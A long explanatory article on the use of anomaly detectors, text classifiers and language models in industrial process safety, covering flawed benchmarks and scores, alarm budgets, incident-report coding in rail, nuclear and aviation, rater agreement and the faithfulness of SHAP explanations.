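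In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors on the simulation and on a small real distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant separates liquids by boiling. The team recorded its 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds while it ran with water, a butanol–water mixture and a mixture containing ethers known as OME. Faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operating errors. Some happened naturally, and the team caused others on purpose.

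The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The valve classifier has a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, which gives an F1 of 0.60. The table shows the results for the 30 detectors. For a rough comparison that was not part of the study, the last column shows the F1 of an alarm that is always on, counting each reading separately. Such an alarm has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of faulty readings.

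| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 | Faulty share of test readings | F1 of a permanent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman (simulated) | 0.86 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Real plant, OME | 0.63 | 0.72 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Real plant, butanol–water | 0.54 | 0.62 | 41% | 0.58 |
| Real plant, water | 0.43 | 0.53 | 25% | 0.40 |

On the real plant, the average detector scored close to what a permanent alarm would score. The comparison is not exact, because Hartung and colleagues scored overlapping periods instead of single readings and penalised alarms that covered several faults at once. But it shows that an F1 of 0.5 means little when a third of the data are faulty.

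The team attributes the gap between simulation and reality mainly to the way faults develop. Simulated faults usually appear suddenly and persist, whereas real equipment clogs or wears out gradually. The real sensors were also 5 to 20 times as noisy as the simulated ones, and the plant's controllers masked some faults by correcting for them. For example, if deposits build up in a reactor's cooling system, the controller opens the coolant valve further and the temperature stays normal. A detector that monitors only the temperature will detect nothing until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. A detector that also monitors the valve's position would do better.

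Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which an untrained neural network achieved an F1 above 0.93 on the simulation, so a high score on it may not require learning.

Their real data are an improvement but still lack the events that matter most for safety. Severe equipment failures and chains of failures are too dangerous to cause on purpose, even in a small plant. The team also removed start-up and shutdown from the data. At the imaginary ethylene oxide plant, where the reactor warmed up after each restart, this would have removed the data that showed the hazard.

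Real industrial data remain hard to obtain because companies treat them as confidential. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they call the first collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, although BASF did not let them share every detail about it.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

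The problem goes beyond chemical plants. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined popular test data from web services, spacecraft and other sources, and found that many of the anomalies were trivial to detect. A single line of code could find them in 316 of the 367 series in a collection from Yahoo. For 193 of these, the code only had to flag any jump between consecutive readings that exceeded a fixed number. Wu and Keogh chose the numbers for each series knowing where the anomalies were, so their code can't be fairly compared with a real detector, but it does show that very simple methods can succeed on these data.

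They also found wrong labels. In one signal, for example, only one of two nearly identical drops was labelled an anomaly. In some of the spacecraft data, a single anomaly filled more than half of the test period. Other recordings stop when the equipment breaks down, so a detector that always flags the final stretch will score well. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction*, a 2026 paper, reports that six widely used collections, including one from a water-treatment test plant called SWaT, still have problems of this kind.

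The timing of an alarm also matters. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils one batch each night. A detector that catches the first bad night could save all ten batches, while one that catches the last saves only one. Both detectors get the same score if it only counts detected anomalies, but the early alarm is more useful when a barrier is deteriorating.

Scoring rules can inflate results even when the data are sound. A widely used rule called point adjustment counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector raises a single alarm anywhere within it. This is partly reasonable, since an operator may need only one alarm to respond. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the rule raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change in its alarms.

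Random alarms benefit as well. Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including one fault that lasts for 300, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. The chance that at least one alarm falls within the fault is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, the detector flags three faulty readings and 97 normal ones. Point adjustment counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them, so the three correct alarms become 300. Precision rises from 3% to 76%, recall from 1% to 100%, and F1 from 0.015 to 0.86. The rule still counts false alarms one reading at a time, so it favours any detector that raises enough alarms for at least one to fall within a long fault.

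Researchers have since proposed better scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 of them on 250 series that Wu and Keogh had built to avoid the earlier flaws. It measured how often a random detector reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. A single random run did so on at most 11% of the series under any of the new scores. But reporting only the best of 41 random runs raised the share to 98% for the affiliation-F1 score and to about 60% for scores based on the trade-off between recall and false-alarm rate. For most scores based on precision and recall, the share stayed below 15%.

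As with the MHIDAS models, a random ranking has a precision close to the base rate, and when faults are rare, repeated attempts can raise that precision only slightly. A company choosing a detector should therefore ask which score the supplier used and how many versions the supplier tried before reporting it.

### Setting an alarm budget

An operator can avoid much of this confusion by starting with the number of false alarms that staff can handle. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) evaluated detectors this way. Engineers fix the false-alarm rate, use the detector's scores for normal readings to find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate, and measure recall at that threshold. By contrast, F1 depends on the threshold the researchers chose, often the one that gave the best result, and the area under a curve also includes thresholds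 that no control room would accept.

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean regular false alarms, as with the once-a-minute detector described earlier. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three.

Blakely tested 11 detectors at a rate of 0.1% on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The test events were artificial changes to recorded data, not real faults, but some resembled equipment problems. The table gives the share of affected readings that the best detector of each kind flagged. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, and the others are neural networks.

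| Problem | Classical, simulation | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulation | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sensor losing precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Staff may still notice a problem even if the detector flags only a small share of the affected readings. If a drift lasted an hour and the detector flagged 10% of the 120 readings, staff would see about 12 alarms. If it flagged 1%, they would see about one, which would be hard to tell from a false alarm.

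The results also show that detectors can have specific blind spots. One classical detector responds to how fast readings change. It ranked readings from a sensor stuck at a fixed value as slightly less suspicious than normal ones, because a stuck sensor has no noise. Detectors that used the values themselves found the same fault easily. An operator who uses several detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

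In this test the classical methods clearly beat the neural networks, whereas in the Munich study several neural networks beat all the classical methods. The results may differ because Hartung and colleagues tuned each method to their data, while Blakely used fixed settings, and because the sodium facility was in steady operation almost the whole time. Blakely expects that neural networks could outperform classical methods in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes product. For a plant in steady operation, these results give little reason to prefer an opaque detector to a simpler one without first comparing the two on the plant's own data.

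Blakely's thresholds came from data that the detectors had also trained on, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher than 0.1%. Operators should avoid this overlap, and engineers can check the rate on a later period of normal operation.

The people who have to respond to alarms should set the false-alarm budget. Suppose operators at the ethylene oxide plant can spare an hour in each 12-hour shift to check detector alarms, and each check takes ten minutes. They can check 12 alarms a day. If two of those are likely to be real, they can handle ten false ones, so a single detector could have a false-alarm rate of about 0.35%. If 200 detectors share the same operators, each can raise only one false alarm every 20 days, a rate of about 0.002%. A detector with good recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may detect very few real events at 0.002%.

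If the detector's recall is too low within the alarm budget, raising the budget will not help unless staff have time to check the extra alarms. To make time, the operator could hire more staff, speed up the checks or use fewer detectors. A clear, reliable explanation for each alarm might also shorten the checks.

### What happens in an alarm flood

A daily budget can still fail because alarms cluster. The ammonia plant averaged about 220 alarms a day over the four months, but roughly 850 a day in the worst month and about a dozen in the other three. That worst month averaged nearly six alarms every ten minutes, around the clock. Process engineers commonly call it an alarm flood when one operator receives more than ten new alarms in ten minutes.

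Extra detectors could make an alarm flood worse. When a reactor overheats, temperatures, pressures and flows change together, so detectors that share those readings are likely to raise alarms at the same time. Their false alarms may also coincide, for example during a restart that was missing from the training data. Operators therefore need a limit on alarms in any ten-minute period as well as a daily limit.

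In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and divided them into four groups with different kinds of support. One group saw every alarm, while another had a system that filtered out the less critical ones. Each participant handled two simpler faults and then a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. During the cooling failure, they had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

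Filtering the alarms made no clear difference to errors in the simpler cases. During the flood, the group with filtered alarms had a lower error rate (*p* = 0.034, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if filtering had no effect). That group also kept the reactor under control for longer, but its adjustments to the cooling system were further from the values in the written procedure.

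The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. At least seven were below it, so filtering probably had some effect, but the result for errors could still be due to chance. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and that something would soon go wrong. An operator at work may have spent months checking false alarms from the same detector before a real fault occurs, and an 18-minute exercise cannot show how that experience changes the operator's response.

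A filter can hide a real warning, as can the classifier that sorts unusual flights. A safer design would keep every alarm in the log and use the filter only to decide which ones interrupt the operator. Engineers could then review the hidden alarms after each incident and count how many should have been shown.

Many warnings about barriers do not need to reach the control room. If a shutdown valve is getting slower over several months, the detector can add it to a weekly list for the maintenance planner. The number of valves that technicians can inspect in a week then limits how many warnings the plant can handle, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection rather than distracting an operator during an emergency. But if a gas sensor suddenly stops working, the plant may already have lost a barrier, and an operator has to decide whether it is safe to keep running.

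## Can they read incident reports well enough to support an investigation?

Instruments can record that a shutdown valve closed slowly, but not that an operator believed it had closed. Investigators usually have to find that kind of detail in written reports, and there can be far too many to read. According to the University of Huddersfield, British railway employees write more than 300,000 near-miss reports a year.

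To manage this much text, companies use software that assigns each report to a cause, a hazard or a barrier and counts the reports in each category by month or site. Managers then send inspectors or investigators where a count is high or rising, so misclassified reports can send them to the wrong place.

Suppose 5% of a plant's reports really concern sluggish valves. A classifier recognises 80% of them, but also puts 10% of all other reports in the same category:

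recorded share = 0.80 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13.5%

If the true share doubles to 10%, the recorded share that managers see rises by only about a quarter, to 17%.

### One report, read two ways

A technician at the ethylene oxide plant might write: "Restart after trip. Shutdown valve slow to close on test. No leak. Operator thought it was shut. Freed it and carried on."

A keyword classifier looks for words that a specialist has linked to each category. Suppose the specialist listed "leak" under loss of containment, "slow to close" under valve faults and "operator error" under human factors. The classifier would correctly file the report under valve faults, but it would also file it under loss of containment because it ignores the word "no". It would miss the operator's mistaken belief because the technician didn't write "operator error". These mistakes are easy to trace because anyone can see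 which words produced each result.

A language model processes the whole passage and generates a summary piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step. The summary would probably be right that nothing leaked and that the operator was mistaken about the valve. It might also include the claim that poor lubrication had made the valve stick. The technician wrote nothing about lubrication, but valves often stick for that reason, so the claim is a likely continuation. An investigator who read only the summary could not tell which details came from the technician.

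### Railway close calls on a bow-tie

*From free-text to structured safety management* (Hughes, Shipp and colleagues, 2018) used keywords to connect railway reports to safety barriers. On a bow-tie diagram, a threat pathway is the line from a hazard through the preventive barriers to the unwanted event at the knot. The British railway's diagram for slips, trips and falls among workers has six pathways: missing safety equipment, poor underfoot conditions, human error, poor visibility, unsuitable footwear and poor housekeeping. If reports about one pathway increase, managers know which barriers to check.

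The team's software listed the most common sequences of one to five words in reports that staff had filed as slips, trips and falls. A railway safety specialist chose the sequences that indicated each pathway, such as "slippery" for underfoot conditions, then tested the list on sample reports and revised it. The software sorted 219,231 "close calls" (reports of hazards) from October 2013 to February 2015 in about 15 seconds. The team estimated that a person reading five a minute would need about 100 working days.

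To check the results, an analyst classified 100 randomly chosen reports by hand. If the analyst was always right, the software got 35 of them wrong.

| Category | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Poor housekeeping | 31 | 8 |
| Poor underfoot conditions | 20 | 9 |
| Missing safety equipment | 4 | 10 |
| Human error | 0 | 3 |
| Not a slip, trip or fall hazard | 10 | 5 |

With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be about nine percentage points higher or lower. The method did best on common physical conditions, which workers describe with a fairly small vocabulary. Human error is harder to recognise from single words, and three cases are too few to measure how much harder. Spelling also caused trouble. The team found ten misspellings of "palisade" alone.

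The counts are weaker evidence of where hazards are not occurring than Hughes and colleagues suggest. Hazards are under-reported and, as the team points out, workers mostly report physical conditions, while some barriers on the diagram are organisational, such as auditing. Few reports about auditing may only mean that track workers don't see it.

The method can also miss a hazard that is not on the diagram. The team's remedy is to run the software with all the railway's bow-ties and then examine the reports that match none of them. These reports may be the most useful output for finding new hazards.

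Later work confirmed how difficult the text is. Hughes, Van Gulijk and El Rashidy, in *An interactive machine-learning method to obtain safety information from free text*, used more than 800,000 hazard records and found that standard techniques were between 0% and 60% accurate, so they developed a workflow that uses several. Van Gulijk, Figueres-Esteban and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating incident reports in bow-ties with Big Data techniques*, used text analysis to select individual reports for import into bow-tie software. This is a better use for an inaccurate classifier, because a person can discard a wrongly selected report in seconds. The 2018 railway study concluded that it would be unsafe to commit to safety measures based on its counts alone.

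### Screening reports at nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant, a classifier can affect whether anyone investigates a problem. Staff write condition reports about anything that may be wrong, from a crack in a sidewalk to a potentially unsafe plant condition, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, published by NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body. Screeners, often a committee, decide whether each report describes a "condition adverse to quality", how severe it is and how much effort to spend on it.

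The most detailed account of automated screening is *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) commissioned from Nuclearn. Nuclearn develops AI for nuclear plants, so it has an interest in the subject. The report includes a survey of unnamed utilities, and the table shows the three with the most useful results.

| Utility | Approach | Result |
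|---|---|---|
| D | IBM's Watson, first trained on 750 reports | 96.9% accuracy on priority and 83.1% on severity, after further training |
| E | In-house mix of rules and machine learning | About 79% accuracy, too low to automate |
| G | In-house neural networks | About 20% of reports screened automatically, with no known errors in severity |

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for the valves, because so few reports are significant (fewer than 1% at another utility). Utility D's plant produces about 9,000 reports a year, and at 96.9% accuracy some 280 would get the wrong priority. EPRI doesn't say how many of the errors were serious conditions that the model classed as minor. The plant nevertheless dropped its screening meeting and began to "grade by exception".

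Utility G was more cautious. It used its model only for recommendations for almost two years, then automated the reports on which the model was most confident. EPRI gives a formula for the lowest confidence at which automation pays:

minimum confidence = cost of an error / (saving from a correct decision + cost of an error)

In EPRI's example, an error costs $2,400 and a correct decision saves $100, so the minimum confidence is 96%. If errors cost $100,000 on average, perhaps because a few led to serious equipment damage, the minimum would be 99.9%. The formula works only if a model that is 96% confident is right 96% of the time, and EPRI warns that confidence values are almost always inaccurate. It recommends starting with very high thresholds.

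Mistakes in automated screening can also go unnoticed. Suppose a model wrongly classes a sluggish valve as minor. Nobody evaluates the valve, so nobody records that the classification was wrong. If the plant then uses the model's decisions to retrain it, the model will class such valves as minor with more confidence. EPRI therefore recommends leaving automated decisions out of the training data and sending a random 5–10% of the reports through ordinary screening, without telling the screeners which ones they are.

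Even this check could miss rare errors. Utility G handles about 20,000 reports a year, so it would automate about 4,000. If the model classed 20 serious reports among those as minor, a 5% sample would contain one of them on average and would have a more than one-in-three chance of containing none. EPRI found no specific quality-control methods at any of the utilities and no monitoring of the software once it was in use. Most relied on staff to review the model's answers during normal screening, but people may be less likely to question an answer they can already see. The survey is over four years old, so practice may have improved.

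EPRI advises plants to automate trend codes first, the labels they use to find recurring problems, because mistakes there carry little operational or regulatory risk. That is reasonable for a single report, but investigators may use the codes to look for earlier events, and a consistent error could hide a series of them. Utility G has automated all its trend coding since 2019.

The same records can also influence what a regulator looks at. Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan (2021) described a project by the utility Exelon and Idaho National Laboratory (INL) that used condition reports to prepare for inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *MIRACLE*, an INL screening tool, gives a confidence score for whether a report describes an adverse condition. A plant could use such a score to set the order in which people read reports, while still having them read every report.

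### Language models on aviation reports

Language models can handle negation and unfamiliar wording, but assigning causes is harder. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tested them on about 100 NTSB accident narratives. The models had to assign each accident to one or more of ten human-factors categories, including errors of judgement, the pilot's condition and training. The team also trained a small Llama model for the task by rewarding it for correct answers.

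| Model | Every category right | At least one right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 12% | 83% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama, trained for the task | 18% | 88% | 52% | 69% |

The recall figures for GPT-5-mini and Gemini are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores. GPT-5-mini found most of the correct categories, but nearly two-thirds of the categories it assigned were wrong. "At least one right" is a generous measure, since a model that assigned all ten categories to every accident would score 100%. An investigator might still find GPT-5-mini's answers useful as a list of possible causes to check, but counts based on those answers would greatly exaggerate how common most causes are.

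These models were small even for 2025, and current ones are far more capable. The results are therefore better evidence of how much the choice of measure matters than of what language models can do now.

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, used language models to suggest hazards instead of classifying past events. An analyst names an outcome, such as damage to an aircraft on final approach in clear weather. The model then lists contributing factors and describes how they might combine. The data come from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others.

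In a second version, a search algorithm chooses the factors and the language model writes only the story. The algorithm favours combinations with a high "plausibility". For *p* factors, this is:

plausibility = Σ (combinations of *k* factors seen before with this outcome) / (all possible combinations of *k* factors), for *k* = 1 to *p*

Suppose icing and a communication breakdown have each occurred in emergency landings, but never together. The score is 2/2 for the individual factors plus 0/1 for the pair, which gives 1 out of a possible 2. A combination counts the same whether it occurred once or a thousand times, so the score is not a probability, as Mascia and colleagues stress.

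The team judged each scenario's realism by how closely it resembled a real report kept out of the model's examples. This is a sensible way to catch nonsense, but a real hazard unlike anything in the database would get a low score.

### How far do people agree?

Testing a classifier requires correct answers to compare it with, but people who code reports often disagree. In the Norwegian workshop described earlier, participants' agreement on how shutdown valves had failed averaged only 41%. *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025) found that one pair of experts agreed on 74% of the road-crash reports they reviewed and another pair on 61%. The best model agreed with one expert on 73%, about as often as a colleague agreed with that expert.

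Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two coders each apply the code "operator error" to 20 of the same 100 reports.

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A applies the code** | 10 | 10 |
| **Coder A does not** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 reports. If each had picked 20 at random, both would have applied the code to about 4% of the reports (0.2 × 0.2) and withheld it from 64% (0.8 × 0.8), giving 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

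κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the coders agree 80% of the time overall, but when one applies the code, the other does so only half the time. If coder A's answers were the labels and coder B were a detector, the detector's precision and recall would both be 50%.

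Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of 0.00. One had answered "yes" every time and the other 98 times, so the agreement expected by chance was also 98%. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of software risks with one derived from incidents and found a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes chance-level agreement. For a rare category of incident, publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements is therefore more informative than publishing kappa alone.

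Disagreement limits how well even an excellent model can score. If the labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a model with true accuracy *a* makes its mistakes independently, then:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. A model that has learned the coders' mistakes can score higher than the perfect one. The effect is larger when a model has to get several codes right. If two experts agreed 90% of the time on each of ten categories, independently, they would choose the same set for only 35% of accidents (0.9¹⁰). This may partly explain the low scores for getting every category right in the aviation test.

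EPRI estimates that people at nuclear plants make errors in 1–2% of the most important fields but in more than 25% of trend codes. These figures come from experience, not a controlled study. If they are roughly right, a model with 80% accuracy would be far worse than people at filling in the most important fields and possibly as good at assigning trend codes. A company should therefore have two people code the same sample independently and resolve their disagreements before it decides what score a model must reach.

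### From a pattern to a cause

Even perfect coding would only organise what people wrote. Suppose the ethylene oxide plant's report form has a field for the shift but not for whether the plant was restarting. A model finds valve trouble in 35% of night-shift reports and 10% of day-shift reports. The difference could lead an investigator to suspect the night crew, even if restarts explain it. The next table separates the same reports by what the plant was doing.

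| | Night reports | With valve trouble | Day reports | With valve trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Normal running | 40 | 2 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |
| **All** | **120** | **42 (35%)** | **180** | **18 (10%)** |

Valve trouble is common at night because most of the reports about restarts come from the night shift. Once you account for restarts, the shift makes no difference. If nobody recorded the restarts, a better language model couldn't be used to discover this from the reports, but an investigator could get the restart times from the plant's instruments.

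Investigators' habits can have the same effect as a badly designed form. If they always ask what the operator did and seldom ask who planned the maintenance, their reports will contain many operator errors and few planning errors. The Norwegian investigations described earlier that left out maintenance may be an example. A model trained on such reports could seem to confirm that operators were the main problem.

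Predicting a pilot's decision from incident reports does not necessarily explain it. *AI-Driven Modeling of Near-Mid-Air Collisions* (2026) used 13,111 reports from NASA's system, dated 1988 to 2025, to predict whether a pilot took evasive action. Another stated goal was to reveal why pilots make that decision. The distance by which the aircraft missed each other was one of the most influential inputs. But evasive action changes that distance, so the distance is partly a result of the decision the model is supposed to explain. The pilots also wrote their accounts already knowing what they had done. And a pilot who never saw the other aircraft may not have known there was anything to report.

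The study's seven topics, including communication and visibility problems, may still be worth investigating. To show that one of them causes near-collisions, researchers would need to compare the reports with ordinary flights. If 30% of near-collision reports mention a busy radio frequency, that suggests a link only if the frequency is busy much less often on flights without a near-collision. Even then, the cause may be busy airspace, which also makes radio frequencies busy. A simulator experiment that changed only the radio traffic would be stronger evidence.

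Software can still help investigators find relevant reports. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a valve has stuck before, and 20 of a company's 20,000 reports describe the same fault. Reading all 20,000 at five a minute would take about 67 hours. A search that returned 200 reports, including 16 of the 20, would leave 40 minutes of reading. The investigator could then check the originals and interview the people who wrote them, without relying on the software to identify the cause. Without such a search, nobody would ever read most of the company's reports again. The main risk is that a search finds nothing and the investigator wrongly concludes that the fault is new.

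### Invented details and unstable answers

Language models were still inventing causes in October 2026. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test based on incident reports from cloud-computing services, found that the invented causes were plausible and that the models also left out important technical details. In one case, file uploads had failed because of a changed setting on a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer gave the cause as a general fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The answer still scored highly on common automatic measures because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the correct one. The test covered cloud outages rather than chemical releases, but safety investigators have the same problem when a short report leaves out the cause.

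Models can also invent human-factors codes that do not exist. Ahmadi and colleagues deducted 0.25 points for each one. Late in training, the typical deduction was still 0.2 to 0.4 points per answer, or roughly one invented code. Software can easily catch these errors by rejecting any code that is not on the official list, but no such list exists for causes written in ordinary sentences.

Mascia and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the instructions raised the share of valid outputs by about 52% on average, while simple further training lowered it. When the search algorithm chose the factors, the standard deviation of the stories' realism scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02. The stories varied less in how closely they resembled real reports, but this does not mean that a model would give the same causes for the same accident twice.

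An investigator can test whether a model reads a report consistently by running the same report through it several times. Many systems add randomness when they choose words, so the answers may differ. If they do, the investigator has good reason to distrust the conclusion. Identical answers are only weak evidence for it, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The supplier may also update the model between runs, so the investigator needs to record which version produced each answer.

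*Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models form hypotheses, uses a helpful format. Its instructions ask for several explanations of an accident, each with a numbered list of supporting facts from the file. Software can check whether a quoted sentence really appears in the file, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the explanation. The evidence an investigator needs depends on the kind of claim:

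| Claim | What the investigator must be able to trace |
|---|---|
| The valve stuck during a restart. | The original sentence, who wrote it and when, and whether the writer saw it happen |
| Sixteen earlier reports describe the same fault. | The 16 reports, the search terms, the records searched and a check of what the search missed |
| The software classed an earlier report as minor. | The text it received, the model version, the available categories, the threshold and any later change by a person |
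| Restarts make the valve stick. | Evidence from outside the reports, such as closing times or a physical test |

EPRI recommends that the plant keep most of the information listed in the third row for every automated decision, so that it can reconstruct exactly how the system worked at the time.

Mascia and colleagues attach the most similar real reports to each scenario, but they kept those reports out of the model's examples. The links show that something comparable has happened before, but they don't show where the model got its details, so they are weaker than links to sources.

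People can also lose track of their sources. The paper illustrates the NASA database with a report in which a crew received a warning about the aircraft's slats, declared an emergency and landed. Its explanation of the case mentions a pilot who could not reduce power and requested a 360-degree turn, but neither detail appears in the printed narrative. These details may come from another part of the record or from a different report, and a reader would need the record number to find out.

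## Do explanations let people catch a detector's mistakes?

An operator can't trace an opaque detector's score to a source the way an investigator can trace a claim about an incident report to a sentence in it. Suppliers therefore often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the score. This is usually an attribution, which gives a number for how much each reading contributed to the score. An operator who sees that an alarm came mainly from a gauge known to be broken can dismiss the alarm. This works only if the attribution describes the detector correctly and the operator notices when something in it is wrong.

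### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. It divides the rise in the detector's score among the readings, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a detector at the ethylene oxide plant uses two readings, reactor pressure and temperature, and both are unusually high. The software calculates the detector's score with neither reading, with each one alone and with both. The detector requires a value for every input, so the software usually replaces an omitted reading with typical values from past data.

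| Readings included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Pressure only | 0.3 |
| Temperature only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Adding pressure first raises the score by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. Adding it after temperature raises the score by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. SHAP credits pressure with the average of these increases, 0.4. Temperature adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.3. The two credits add up to 0.7, the difference between the final score and the starting score.

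For a detector with *M* readings, the credit for reading *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group of readings *S* that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of readings in the group, and *f* is the score. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Two readings have four combinations, but 53 have about nine quadrillion, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them or uses a shortcut designed for one kind of model.

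The operator can see from the credits that both readings raised the score and that pressure contributed slightly more, which might be a good reason to check the pressure gauge first. But the credits don't show how the readings work together. If the effects of pressure and temperature added up, the score with both high would be 0.4. The other 0.4 appears only when both readings are high, and SHAP splits it equally between them, so the operator can't tell it apart from their separate effects.

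The credits also don't identify the physical cause. A blocked outlet, a failing coolant pump or two badly calibrated instruments could all produce the same readings and therefore the same credits. The credits don't show whether the alarm is correct either, since those for a false alarm look just as tidy.

### SHAP on simulated process faults

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which has 41 measurements and 12 controls. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each reading along the way.

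In one fault, the temperature of the water that cools the reactor varies. Both methods gave the highest attributions to the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. But the same three variables stood out for reactor faults in general, including a sticking cooling-water valve. The attributions would therefore send an operator to the right part of the plant, but they wouldn't show whether the water temperature was varying or the valve was sticking.

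The two methods disagreed about a fault in which the composition of a feed stream varies, although the network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy. The team normalised the credits in the table, so each one shows a reading's importance relative to the other readings within the same method.

| Variable | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of water leaving the reactor's cooling system | 6.37 | 1.60 |
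| Reactor cooling-water valve | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Temperature of water leaving the separator's cooling system | −0.24 | 2.28 |

An operator using the first method would look at the reactor's cooling, and one using SHAP would look at the compressor. Neither method ranked a composition measurement in its top two, even though composition was the cause and the simulation measures it at several points.

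Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be the more informative method, because the variables it ranked highly had moved further from normal. This is weak evidence, since a reading can move far from normal without the network using it. The methods also differed on three other faults. The study did not test whether operators could use either display.

Raw credits can also be almost impossible to read. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, studied machines that crimp electrical wires into terminals. Each crimp produces a force curve of 500 points. In one example, the nine most important points had credits of 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 had a combined credit of 0.66. The team redesigned the display to relate the credits to features of the curve that operators recognise, and experts judged the result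 relevant and easy to interpret. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that an operator would catch a wrong classification.

### Does the attribution describe the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model really computes. People can't judge this by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this with image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution for images, highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. A faithful map should change completely, because randomizing the weights erases what the network learned.

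Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled, but the map still showed the outline of the bird in the original photograph, so a person looking at it might not have noticed anything wrong.

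These results are eight years old and concern images, but the test takes little effort and a plant could use it on any detector. Engineers would randomise the weights in a copy of the valve classifier and recalculate the credits. If actuator pressure still got most of the credit, the displayed credits would not reflect anything the classifier had learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method's output can depend on the weights and still represent them badly.

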